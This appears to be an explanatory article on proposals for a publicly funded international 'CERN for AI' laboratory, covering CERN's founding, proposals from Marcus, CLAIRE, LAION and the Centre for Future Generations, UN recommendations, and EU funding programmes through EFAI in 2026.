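# "CERN for AI": proposals for an international public AI research laboratory

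## What a "CERN for AI" is and where the idea came from

A "CERN for AI" is a publicly funded AI research laboratory that several countries share. The name comes from CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and politicians have used it for plans as different as a scientific project with one goal, a chain of European institutes, a supercomputer for academics and a safety laboratory. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes the proposal in the broadest terms, as an international coalition for AI research with CERN's scale and collaborative spirit. In *CERN for AI*, the most detailed blueprint, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues present their plan as "the EU's seat at the table". The European Commission has adopted the name "CERN for AI" for its own projects. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage calls the phrase clunky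 and says he only slightly prefers it to "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thinks could also refer to various things.

CERN itself is a treaty organisation. Twelve states signed its convention in 1953, and it came into being in September 1954. They wanted to share the cost of a machine that none of them would pay for alone, and to stop European physicists leaving for the United States. CERN now has 25 member states and a 2026 budget of CHF 1,515 million. Most of this comes from the members, on a scale that their Council approves each year. Under CERN's 2026 scale, the members owe CHF 1,232 million in total, of which Germany pays 20 per cent, the United Kingdom 15, France 13 and Estonia less than 0.2. CERN has never been an EU body, although EU politicians like to cite it as one of Europe's successes. A historian of science points out in Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) that the founders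 included Communist Yugoslavia, and that CERN and the EU's predecessors did not cooperate during the Cold War.

### How a few organisers built CERN

Nuclear energy was the great hope of the early 1950s, and CERN benefited from the enthusiasm, but its founding scientists kept energy research out of the laboratory because its military and industrial uses made it too sensitive for governments to share. They chose instead to build a particle accelerator, a machine that drives particles to very high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. It was expensive and, as Shells and Pebbles explains, had little or no direct military use. The convention, quoted in CERN's *Where did it all begin?*, likewise says that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. AI fits the CERN precedent worst on this point, because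 armies and companies both want it. Governments that pooled their AI research would be sharing the kind of sensitive work that CERN's founders deliberately excluded.

CERN credits its origin to a small number of "visionary scientists". The usual account begins with the French Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie, who called for a European laboratory in a message to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Seifert, who would like to help bring about a CERN for AI, says de Broglie contributed little beyond his name. He credits the work to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had turned down a chair in Chicago to rebuild physics at home; the American Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi; and Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science division. Rabi proposed a resolution on regional laboratories to UNESCO in June 1950, and Amaldi and Auger then travelled around Europe persuading governments to support the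 idea.

Seifert also says the Americans had a strategic motive: they wanted to tie West Germany into Europe and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He labels his piece "~propaganda" and says he inferred much of it from 20 hours of research, so his claims about Washington's intentions are best read as guesses. His account of the organisers has better support. In CERN Courier's *Edoardo Amaldi and the birth of Big Science* (2025), Amaldi's son Ugo, a CERN physicist, recalls that Rabi came to Rome to discuss the plan with his father shortly before the UNESCO speech. Ugo is not an impartial witness, but CERN Courier's *Edoardo Amaldi* (2008) also calls Amaldi and Auger the driving force.

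According to Ugo Amaldi's account, the eminent physicists Niels Bohr, James Chadwick and Hendrik Kramers doubted that anyone should start a laboratory from scratch and preferred to coordinate the national ones. Auger and Edoardo Amaldi changed the plan to address some of their concerns. Britain saw little need for another machine because it already had good ones. When Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, dismissed CERN as one more "European paper mill", Edoardo Amaldi, who was usually composed, lost his temper. Britain began contributing money after that, at first as gifts. Italy, France and Belgium had funded the first expert meetings with $10,000, and in 1954 Edoardo Amaldi let construction start before the member states had finished ratifying the convention.

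Despite the impatience to get it built, CERN's large proton synchrotron did not run until 1959, ten years after the Lausanne conference. AI hardware goes through several generations in that time.

### Why computing power is the part that resembles a collider

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable of its time. Developers train these models on specialised chips called accelerators, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and are unrelated to particle accelerators. Compute is the computing power available for training and running models. A common measure is the GPU-hour, which is one accelerator running for one hour. Training sets the values of a model's parameters, also called weights, and there are often many billions of them. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, which lets anyone with enough hardware run and modify it.

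Compute seems the part of AI research most like a collider. One person with a laptop can come up with a new idea, but training a large model takes thousands of linked accelerators running for weeks. That is far more than a university department can buy and more than most teams need all year round, so it makes sense to share one large machine. Some researchers already do this. *Open-source AI*, an April 2023 news report by Hahn, describes how Jenia Jitsev, who leads a research group at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, applied with colleagues for time on its JUWELS machine, much as physicists apply for time on a particle beam. JUWELS had about 4,000 accelerators and was one of the largest computers in Europe, but Jitsev still thought it too small compared with what the industrial laboratories had.

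The comparison with CERN has limits. No company wants a collider, but AI companies buy enormous numbers of AI chips, so a public laboratory would have to compete with them for chips and for the people who know how to use them. AI chips are also out of date within a few years, whereas a collider's infrastructure stays useful for decades. CERN installed its current machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in the tunnel that had housed the previous one.

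### Gary Marcus and the machine that reads

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus brought the comparison with CERN into public debate in a 2017 New York Times essay. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result as a public good. He argued that neither university laboratories nor companies were suited to AI's central problem, and used reading as his example. To understand a text, a program has to parse the sentences, connect them with other knowledge and work out what the writer left unsaid. He thought each of those tasks was a lifetime's work for a university laboratory. Google and Facebook had the resources, but in his view they focused on placing advertisements and screening videos because they had to report results every quarter. Marcus looked "with envy" at CERN, which had thousands of scientists, ran tightly defined projects and shared its results with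 the world. OpenAI, then among the largest efforts to do AI research in the open, had about 50 staff.

Marcus's proposal rested partly on his view that deep learning, which finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, could not produce understanding without explicit models of how the world works. A public laboratory was a way to pay for the research that companies neglected. He was wrong about machine reading, because within a few years companies had built language models that read and summarise long documents, largely by scaling up the method he distrusted. Their success refuted his claim that commercial laboratories were too narrow for a breakthrough, but his worry about who would own one remained and, if anything, became more pressing.

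By the time of Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), a podcast interview, Marcus had moved the mission to medicine. He now wanted systems that could read a scientific experiment, notice whether it had a control group and combine it with other studies. His reasons were the old ones: the problem was too big for a single laboratory and not central enough to business, and society might regret letting Google keep general intelligence to itself. He had one complaint about the people who had taken up his idea. They left out what he considered essential, a shared problem that would rally everyone. (His interviewer remembered first hearing the proposal at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in 2017. Marcus has since dated it to a 2016 talk at the AI for Good conference, but that conference first met in 2017, so the interviewer is probably right.)

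Two years later, Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that his original proposal had met "relatively little response" and reported with some astonishment that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just called for a CERN for AI. He already worried that large companies would end up writing the rules. That autumn, shortly before an international AI summit in Britain, Marcus called for a CERN for AI *safety*, using the same argument he had made for one focused on medicine. He wrote that every large company was making some effort, but nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts or resist users trying to make it misbehave, and the companies' profits did not depend enough on solving such problems.

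Marcus's latest version moves further from his original proposal. *China has all but caught up*, published in July 2026, responded to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that he judged largely on a par with the best American ones. He set out seven options for the US government. One was to buy OpenAI and Anthropic cheaply and turn them into national laboratories for accredited scientists, though he feared what a government might do with the data. His preferred option was to stop trying to "win" and agree with China to treat AI as a global public good, with an international effort in medicine and science. He would also require developers to share their weights, architectures and training data with accredited researchers. Marcus quoted his 2017 essay in support but left out the words about teaching machines to read.

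The mission has changed several times in nine years. The public-good argument has lasted, but the argument from scale has weakened. In 2017 Marcus wanted a large laboratory because nobody else could do the work. By 2026 companies in two countries had done much of it, and he was asking governments to open up what already existed. That would require disclosure laws and a deal between Washington and Beijing, but it is less clear how much of a laboratory it would need.

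### CLAIRE, ELLIS and the loss of talent

A group of European machine-learning scientists had a different worry, closer to Amaldi's, that Europe was losing its best people to American companies and universities. In April 2018 they published an open letter proposing ELLIS, the European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems, with well-funded centres in several countries where those people could have good careers without leaving. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, followed in June. It covered all of AI, while ELLIS concentrated on machine learning, and its founders wanted a central facility like CERN's as well as a network of existing laboratories. CLAIRE has since renamed itself CAIRNE and still campaigns for a CERN for AI, which it now defines by six attributes of CERN.

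The two groups were, in effect, combining CERN with the alternative Bohr had preferred, a network of existing institutes. A network is easier to start because the institutes are already there and no country has to accept the money going to another. But it does less to bring people together in one place, which was a large part of what Amaldi wanted.

### LAION's 100,000 accelerators

LAION, a German non-profit association with a background in open-source software, started a petition in March 2023 to the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Its volunteers had already assembled the public datasets used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), published on openPetition, warned that universities, public agencies and whole countries were coming to depend on a few companies that disclosed almost nothing about their models.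 It proposed a shared public facility with at least 100,000 accelerators, about 25 times as many as JUWELS had, run by experts from the research community and overseen by democratically elected institutions. They would train models comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and publish them with access to the training data. Researchers could then see what a model had learned from, and small companies could adapt it while keeping control of their own data. LAION did not estimate the cost.

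The petition was a response to an open letter that same month calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. LAION argued that a pause would let companies and states advance in secret while public researchers lost the means to check them. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) welcomed the petition on similar grounds, as a sign that governments could build public alternatives as well as restrain commercial ones. According to Hahn, the petition's supporters included the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber and Thomas Wolf, a founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

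LAION also proposed special safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where recognised experts would study high-risk developments and design countermeasures. The idea is sensible but hard to reconcile with the plan's commitment to open release. High-security biology laboratories restrict access to pathogens, and LAION never explained which models, if any, its facility would withhold. The safety objection to open release was already familiar, because OpenAI had by then moved away from releasing its models openly, ostensibly for reasons of security and responsible use, as Open Future noted.

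The petition gathered 3,627 signatures, but it is unclear whether it was ever submitted. The openPetition site gives 1 June 2023 as the date of submission, but also carries a notice that the petitioner never submitted it and marks the final stage as failed. No joint facility followed. Companies have since supplied part of what LAION wanted by releasing open-weight models, including Kimi K3, that are far stronger than GPT-4 was. But open weights do not include the training data, and no elected body oversees the companies that release them.

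### Where the founders disagreed

Marcus wanted a project whose success, in 2017, could have been judged by whether machines learned to read, while LAION wanted a facility that research groups would use for their own purposes. Neither would necessarily have satisfied ELLIS or CLAIRE. A European government that funds a laboratory to keep its researchers will want jobs as well as a supercomputer, because a scientist in California can log in to a machine in Jülich.

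They also had different members in mind. The 2018 groups were thinking of Europe, LAION was thinking of five Western governments, and Marcus eventually had in mind a bargain with China. Supporters of the idea also held opposing views on the pace of AI development. In the spring of 2023, Marcus had signed the letter calling for a pause, while LAION was collecting signatures against it.

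## Choosing the mission, the members and the rules

Anyone designing a CERN for AI has to settle its mission first, because the mission largely determines how much compute the laboratory needs, which countries will want to join and how much of its work it can safely publish. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four possible missions. The laboratory could provide compute for any large AI research project. It could train frontier models itself, aiming to do so safely and share the benefits widely. It could apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. Or it could specialise in AI safety, which here means understanding how AI systems behave and learning to control them.

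### What the laboratory would do

Providing shared compute is the easiest mission to agree on, since governments do not have to choose between research programmes. LAION's petition leaned towards this mission. But many research groups also lack talent and data, and UN advisers on AI wrote in 2024 that compute is worthless without them.

Training frontier models is the most expensive option, and the laboratory would have to pay again for every generation. Sastry and colleagues still see a case for it, because an unelected company that builds a very powerful system makes decisions that could affect all of humanity. A publicly funded laboratory with democratic members would have a better claim to make those decisions, and its incentives would differ from those of a business.

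Work on public goods can be cheaper, because some specialised models achieve impressive results with far less compute than a frontier model needs. The difficulty is choosing problems that companies will not solve anyway.

Safety research has a strong claim to public money. A method for keeping models under control benefits everyone, including the competitors of whoever paid for it, so companies have reason to spend too little on it. But a safety laboratory needs powerful models to study, so it must either depend on companies for access or train the models itself and become a frontier laboratory too.

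Recent proposals mix the four. In January 2025, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, followed their 2024 blueprint with *Building CERN for AI*, a design for the institution. The laboratory's mission would be the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning systems that handle many kinds of task without retraining. Some programmes would do foundational research, for example into what happens inside a neural network. Others would use the resulting methods to build large models, apply them to problems such as running a power grid on renewable energy, or design hardware. The laboratory need not compete at the frontier from the first day, but the think tank wants it to be able to eventually.

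This proposal combines a safety mission with a frontier mission and adds public-good projects. The breadth would help win over ministries with different interests, but it also makes it harder for a director to turn projects down. The think tank expects money to shift towards projects with quick results and would reserve at least 25 per cent of compute and staff spending for foundational research. That minimum is fairly low for a laboratory whose main purpose is to make AI trustworthy.

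A group that met in Bologna in October 2025 proposed a smaller centre, built around theory, in *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025). Pierluigi Contucci is a professor at Bologna and Giorgio Parisi is a Nobel laureate in physics. Their co-signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, as well as Ugo Amaldi, whose father helped to found CERN. The signatories hope that a theory of AI would do for the technology what thermodynamics did for the steam engine. A small permanent staff would work with fellows and visiting scientists to look for models that need less data and compute. At first they would largely use computers that Europe already has.

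Such a centre could start quickly and would waste little money if it failed. But some properties of AI models may appear only in large ones, which a small team with borrowed machines cannot train. The manifesto's signatories also want Europe to match the state of the art elsewhere, which a centre of this size seems unlikely to do unless its theorists find a much cheaper way to build powerful models.

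The newest proposal comes from a user of AI. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician in Montreal, wants publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Every researcher would have free basic access, and projects that needed large amounts of compute or teams of AI agents would apply for more. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, gives four reasons:

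- Some research data are confidential or even classified, and scientists need strong protection and somebody who answers for a breach.
- Prompts and uploaded drafts contain unpublished ideas, which a company's systems might later reproduce or build on.
- Competition rewards companies for speed and spectacle, while science also needs verification, proper credit and people who understand the result. Julia Stadlmann worked for two years to improve a record on the gaps between prime numbers, and AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days.
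- Companies keep their strongest models for their own staff and chosen partners. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with an internal model significantly more capable than any it offered to the public.

These reasons justify different kinds of laboratory. A public computing centre could address most of the confidentiality concern by running an existing open-weight model on its own secure machines, without training one. Unequal access is much harder to fix. As long as companies hold back their best models, scientists with free use of the best public model will still be at a disadvantage, and only a laboratory that trained models as strong as the companies' could close the gap. A government persuaded mainly by the first two reasons could therefore build something far cheaper than a government persuaded by the last.

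### Europe, a club of allies or the whole world

Most of the detailed plans start from Europe but include countries outside the EU. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the board of CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), want a coalition of EU states and "like-minded countries". The Centre for Future Generations would also admit as founders the non-EU members of the European Economic Area (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Britain, Switzerland and Canada. London, Zurich and Toronto are centres of AI research, and the British, Swiss and Canadian governments could contribute substantial money. The think tank also wants non-EU founders to show that the admission rules work. Koukoulopoulos, too, sees an opportunity to include non-EU countries, because in September 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member.

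Later members would join as full or partial members. Full members would pay substantially more, but they could vote and would have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would see only lower-security work. An existing member would act as each applicant's "champion" and handle the early talks. Strategic decisions, including expansion, could require a supermajority of the founders and a supermajority of all full members. The think tank also wants rules for suspending a member's vote or expelling the member, for example for passing technology to others without permission. These provisions are sensible for a laboratory with secrets, but they restrict membership, and the countries most worried about exclusion from AI would probably remain outside.

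A worldwide laboratory would have a stronger claim to act for everyone. Sastry and colleagues note that geopolitical rivals have shared large scientific projects before. The United States, China and Russia are paying for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, and the Soviet Union had cooperation agreements with CERN from 1967. Rival states could build trust by raising their contributions in steps, each waiting for the others to match it before going further. The more a country contributed, the less likely it would be to have a second project of the same size hidden at home. The project could pause if one member had serious safety concerns.

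Past scientific collaborations are less encouraging precedents than they first appear. Russia lost its observer status at CERN in 2022, which shows that political conflict can undo decades of scientific cooperation. A frontier model would also give a rival a much greater immediate advantage than a fusion reactor or collider does. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that such a laboratory could be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that an oppressive government might capture it. They add that there is no agreement on how to govern it. Some writers would go further and give one world laboratory the exclusive right to develop the strongest models.

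The UN's advisers have considered the comparison with CERN but endorsed little of the case for a world laboratory. The Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. According to the UN's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, its 39 experts came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, so their advice committed no government. Their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), listed CERN as an example of pooling research resources. They thought such pooling could help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and that joint research and development for the benefit of people without AI tools or expertise could have an institutional home within one to two years. But they rejected an exact copy of any existing institution and did not propose a single model.

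The experts made seven recommendations in their final report, which the UN published in September 2024: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend a central research laboratory. They mentioned CERN when discussing the training centres, which they hoped might become a "distributed-CERN" across regions, with countries giving one another access to compute. They said explicitly that the network should not concentrate hardware, talent and data, which is what CERN does for physics. The fund would pay for enough shared compute to train small and medium-sized models, for instance to advise farmers in their own language, but it would not guarantee poorer countries the kind of compute that even the richest struggle to buy.

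The experts also decided against a new international AI agency for the time being, having found that governments had little interest in an expensive organisation. They left open the possibility of creating one later, and wrote that if states ever needed enforceable limits on AI, the bargain might include "formal CERN-like commitments" to pool research and share its benefits. The recommendations inspired governments negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement adopted the same month, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The UN's more recent work includes a Lab, but it is meant to connect people and help them put AI governance into practice.

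A government that wants to strengthen its own industry or depend less on American companies has little reason to start with a worldwide body. Poorer countries have more reason to start with one. When the UN's experts published their report, none of the top hundred computing clusters that could train large models was in a developing country, and partial membership of a laboratory in Europe would not necessarily change that.

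### CAIRNE's checklist and a faster alternative

Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to six features, which CAIRNE uses to judge whether a project deserves to be called a "CERN for AI". The Centre for Future Generations had earlier designed its laboratory around speed, and its plan departs from the CERN model on most of these features.

| Feature | CERN, as described by Hoos and Irgens | Plan of the Centre for Future Generations |
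|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An international treaty | A Joint Undertaking under EU law |
| Independence | No direct control by industry, a single state or a body such as the Commission; public money only | Control by member states; money from companies as well as governments |
| Delegates | One scientist and one political delegate per state | One political representative per state; experts advise |
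| Funding | Substantial and stable, sometimes for decades | Money up front for three years, then long-term commitments |
| Location | One site | One secure centre, with partner institutes and computing hubs elsewhere |
| People | Researchers come for a time and then go home | Researchers in many countries take part; outsiders have little access to secure work |

A Joint Undertaking is a body that the EU sets up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run a research programme, often with industry. The Centre for Future Generations commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare it with the legal forms of CERN and several other institutions. The Good Lobby preferred the Joint Undertaking because it can take public and private money, sell what it develops, admit non-EU countries and pay competitive salaries. It can also be set up quickly.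 EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, whereas CERN was founded almost five years after de Broglie's appeal.

EuroHPC struggled to hire staff. It adopted restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require, and EU auditors found that by the end of 2023 it had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. The think tank blames part of EuroHPC's trouble on unclear governance and thinks better statutes would avoid this. That may be right, but the example shows only that a Joint Undertaking can start operating quickly, not that it can compete with AI companies for researchers.

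CAIRNE sees lasting advantages in the slower route, a treaty. A treaty binds governments after the ministers who signed it have left office, and it keeps the laboratory out of the control of the Commission, which CAIRNE accuses of attaching CERN's name to different projects. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, might give the Commission a tie-breaking seat on the board. As a compromise, a Joint Undertaking could start work while governments negotiated a treaty, much as CERN's builders started before ratification. Once the laboratory was running, though, governments would have less reason to finish the negotiations.

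The board is another point of conflict. The Centre for Future Generations would give each member state one political representative, with votes weighted partly by how much the state invests. It would leave scientists off the board because, it argues, AI is already a geopolitical matter and a board that looked neutral would only hide political influence. The representatives would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but stay out of daily business.

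Two boards of independent experts would inform the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission, publish parts of its findings and advise on which programmes to start. The Scaling and Deployment Board would focus on safety and security, help write the rules for dangerous models and check that managers followed them. Since neither board could overrule the politicians, scientists would have less power than at CERN, where every country appoints a scientific delegate to the governing body. Their limited power would matter most when they wanted to delay a model that the member states wanted to use soon.

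For the levels below the board, the think tank borrows its structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that created a forerunner of the internet. A programme director with an ambitious idea would spend three months refining it and defending it before independent experts. If it was approved, the director would have five to seven years to pursue it, with wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. The think tank expects most programmes to fail and would be content if about one in ten met its goal. It admits it was too early to judge ARIA and SPRIN-D, the British and German agencies that have copied the model.

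Dispersed teams are poorly suited to training a large model or handling dangerous findings, so the Centre for Future Generations adds a second track of permanent in-house teams, often in secure buildings. This arrangement is politically attractive because research money can go to several countries while the sensitive work stays in one place. CAIRNE would object that CERN gained its critical mass by bringing people together. Secure work also fits badly with CAIRNE's hope that researchers will come for a while and take what they learn back to their universities and companies.

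The sharpest disagreement is over industry money. CAIRNE wants none, to protect the laboratory's decisions from private interests. The Centre for Future Generations wants companies involved from the start because Europe often fails to turn research into products, and because governments alone may not cover the €30–35 billion it estimates the laboratory would need for its first three years. Companies would have only an advisory role in governance, but they could fund programmes that suited them in exchange for part of the intellectual property. The think tank would limit governments' say over individual programmes in case they favoured their national industries. Letting companies choose which programmes to fund undermines that argument, because they could favour their own interests too.

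Contucci and colleagues take a position between the two. They would put joint projects with industry in a separate foundation and have both scientists and stakeholders on the governing board. They also want several sources of funding, which they think would protect scientific independence. CAIRNE worries about the influence of companies, while the manifesto's mix of funding would guard against dependence on any single funder, including a government.

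### What the laboratory should publish

CERN's duty to publish its results is one of the things people admire most about it. Many supporters of a CERN for AI assume it would be open too, although openness is not among CAIRNE's six features. The Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences, wants a European centre with open databases and code because, it argues, the private sector cannot systematically guarantee the same transparency. Italy's research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, fully supports the plan.

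Particle physicists can publish their results freely because their papers do not give readers a working collider. A model's weights, however, are the working product. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the laboratory cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights does little harm if the model is weak or narrow, but could do a great deal if it can help someone attack computer networks or design a pathogen. A laboratory for general-purpose AI cannot avoid this problem through its choice of subject, the way CERN's founders did.

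The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the laboratory release models in one of three ways, depending on how dangerous each model is. The laboratory would publish the weights of most early models so that small companies could build on them. If a model was too risky for that, the laboratory would license the weights to vetted firms that helped to fund its programmes. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and run those models itself, so that customers could send questions and receive answers but never hold a copy. Research programmes would also have security levels, which managers would assign before work began.

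Sastry and colleagues describe similar options but acknowledge that moving weights safely to a licensed organisation in every member country would be extremely difficult, because each recipient would need very strong security against theft. A larger membership therefore makes secrets harder to keep. They also suggest publishing a model's weights later, once stronger models have overtaken it and the risk looks low. This would help historians of AI and many university researchers, but it would do little for a company that needed a current model.

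A model's grade would affect the laboratory's income. The laboratory would earn nothing from a model it gave away, something from a model it licensed, and possibly more than its programmes cost from a model it ran itself. Its managers would therefore have a financial reason to grade models as dangerous, while member states whose companies want to use a model might prefer to have it graded safe. The Scaling and Deployment Board is meant to be independent of the director, but the member states appoint its members and take the final decision. Restricted release also gives countries a reason to pay for full membership, since they can download an open model without contributing anything.

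Supporters of openness reply, with good reason, that thousands of outside researchers with different interests and no career at stake might notice faults that a few hundred people inside a laboratory will miss. A public laboratory can also hardly expect citizens to trust its models on its word alone. LAION wanted access to training data for much the same reason. The Centre for Future Generations accepts part of this argument and wants protection for whistleblowers, published safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do, even during training. With these measures, the public would learn what the laboratory had found, but outsiders could not repeat the tests.

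The reply works less well for model weights than for papers, test results and much of the code. When an outsider reports a fault in ordinary software, the developer can correct it and send everyone the new version, but an attacker can keep the old version of a published model. The laboratory could let vetted outside researchers examine the weights on its own machines before deciding whether to release them. Contucci and colleagues would allow this, since they favour open-source development only "when it does not endanger the public". They do not say who would decide whether a release is dangerous, and that choice could matter more than the principle itself.

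## Paying for the lab, and what Europe has funded so far

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) estimates that a laboratory able to train frontier models would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Other proposals for a large European effort have ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion. CFG's figure is easier to judge than most because Juijn and colleagues published the assumptions behind it in 2024. They estimated that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 "superchips", each containing two accelerators, to compete with leading companies by 2026.

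| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at about €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts of computing equipment |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A mark-up on the price of the superchips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
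| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with the chips in use 80 per cent of the time |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

More than three-quarters of the money would go on the machine and its buildings, so the total depends mostly on how many chips the laboratory buys. The energy figure looks too high, since the stated price and usage come to only about €0.9 billion. Even if electricity cost twice as much as CFG assumed, the bill would stay below €2 billion. Salaries would take up only a seventh of the budget, even though they would be far above university levels.

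The plan works out at €10.5 billion a year, six or seven times CERN's budget of about CHF 1.5 billion. It would also be harder to sustain, because the chips and their connections, which cost €18 billion, would need replacing within a few years, and CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year. The €31.5 billion would therefore pay for catching up once, and staying level would cost more.

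Juijn and colleagues would put the chips on no more than five campuses, because chips constantly exchange data during training and spreading them across every participating country would slow the work too much. Each campus would have at least 40,000 superchips, enough in 2024 to train models as large as those the leading companies were then developing. A government that pays billions will probably want its own campus, so the limit of five could be one of the hardest parts of the plan to defend. If the research failed, the laboratory could recover some of the money by renting its chips to companies and academics, but the rent would fall as newer chips came out.

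### From a research council to gigafactories

In July 2024 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council. Juijn and colleagues quote her as saying that Europe would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN", and they were confident that she would follow through. But in February 2025 she applied the comparison to computing centres. She was presenting InvestAI, an investment plan that included money for four AI gigafactories, which are very large centres built with public and private money. According to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*, she called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" and said that it would let all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models.

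By July 2026, when the EU asked for bids, the planned number of gigafactories had risen from four to as many as seven. EAIF, an AI newsletter, puts the public money at up to €10 billion and the expected total at more than €30 billion. The EU would contribute up to €500 million to each of four sites and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Those contributions total at most €5 billion, so national governments presumably have to provide the other half of the public money. Eighteen countries have signed a joint procurement agreement. Bids were due by 12 November, and the EU expects to name the winners in early 2027.

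The total is close to CFG's €31.5 billion, but CFG wanted one institution to own the machines and decide what to train on them. The EU is inviting up to seven consortia of technology companies, cloud providers, investors and public organisations to build separate centres for many kinds of customer. About two-thirds of the expected money is private, and those investors will want paying customers. Such a centre could be useful to a public laboratory, but somebody would still have to set up the laboratory and pay for its computing time.

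In October 2026 the Commission opened RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe), its programme for scientists, to pledges from companies and foundations (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). The first contributors include NVIDIA, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral, the publisher Elsevier and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Contributors can offer computing time, access to models, software licences, data or training, and must show lasting support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. RAISE is the closest of the Commission's projects to the research council that von der Leyen promised, because it pools resources for research. But scientists who use a donated model still depend on the company that donated it.

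Adding these programmes together would give a misleading total because they include grants, private investment that has yet to arrive and gifts in kind. Open Future (2026) set out to map the EU's AI funding and find out how much of it the public can trace. A government comparing Europe's spending with the cost of a CERN for AI should count only money that a shared laboratory could direct.

### The European Future AI Initiative

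The first European project that looks like a shared laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the Commission at a Paris summit on 2 December 2026. They intend EFAI to be a non-profit laboratory that practises open science and explores AI beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's press release, describes its field as research that is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs more computing power and engineering than universities can provide. The founders also hope that it will keep talented researchers in Europe and produce new companies.

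EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits (the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl) and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million of this over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers. Each country's contribution is still to be settled, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

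EFAI's founders have chosen to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets several EU states run a digital project together. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. An existing EDIC for language technology is a discouraging precedent. Its 16 member states wanted to train models in their own languages, but Juijn and colleagues thought its budget of under €100 million was far too small to produce competitive ones. EFAI has more than ten times as much money and fewer founders. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

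EFAI appears to be the Frontier AI Initiative under a new name. France, Germany and the Commission announced that project in November 2025 and planned to launch it in March 2026, but the launch came about eight months late. Thirty leading researchers had backed it by January 2026, according to an internal document reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A month later, its funding, location and leadership were still undecided, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

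The early research priorities were reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI agents, robots and other physical systems, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. Companies already work on all four, and agents are among their main products. If EFAI keeps this list, it will have to show which parts of these fields companies neglect, or it will compete with them on a far smaller budget.

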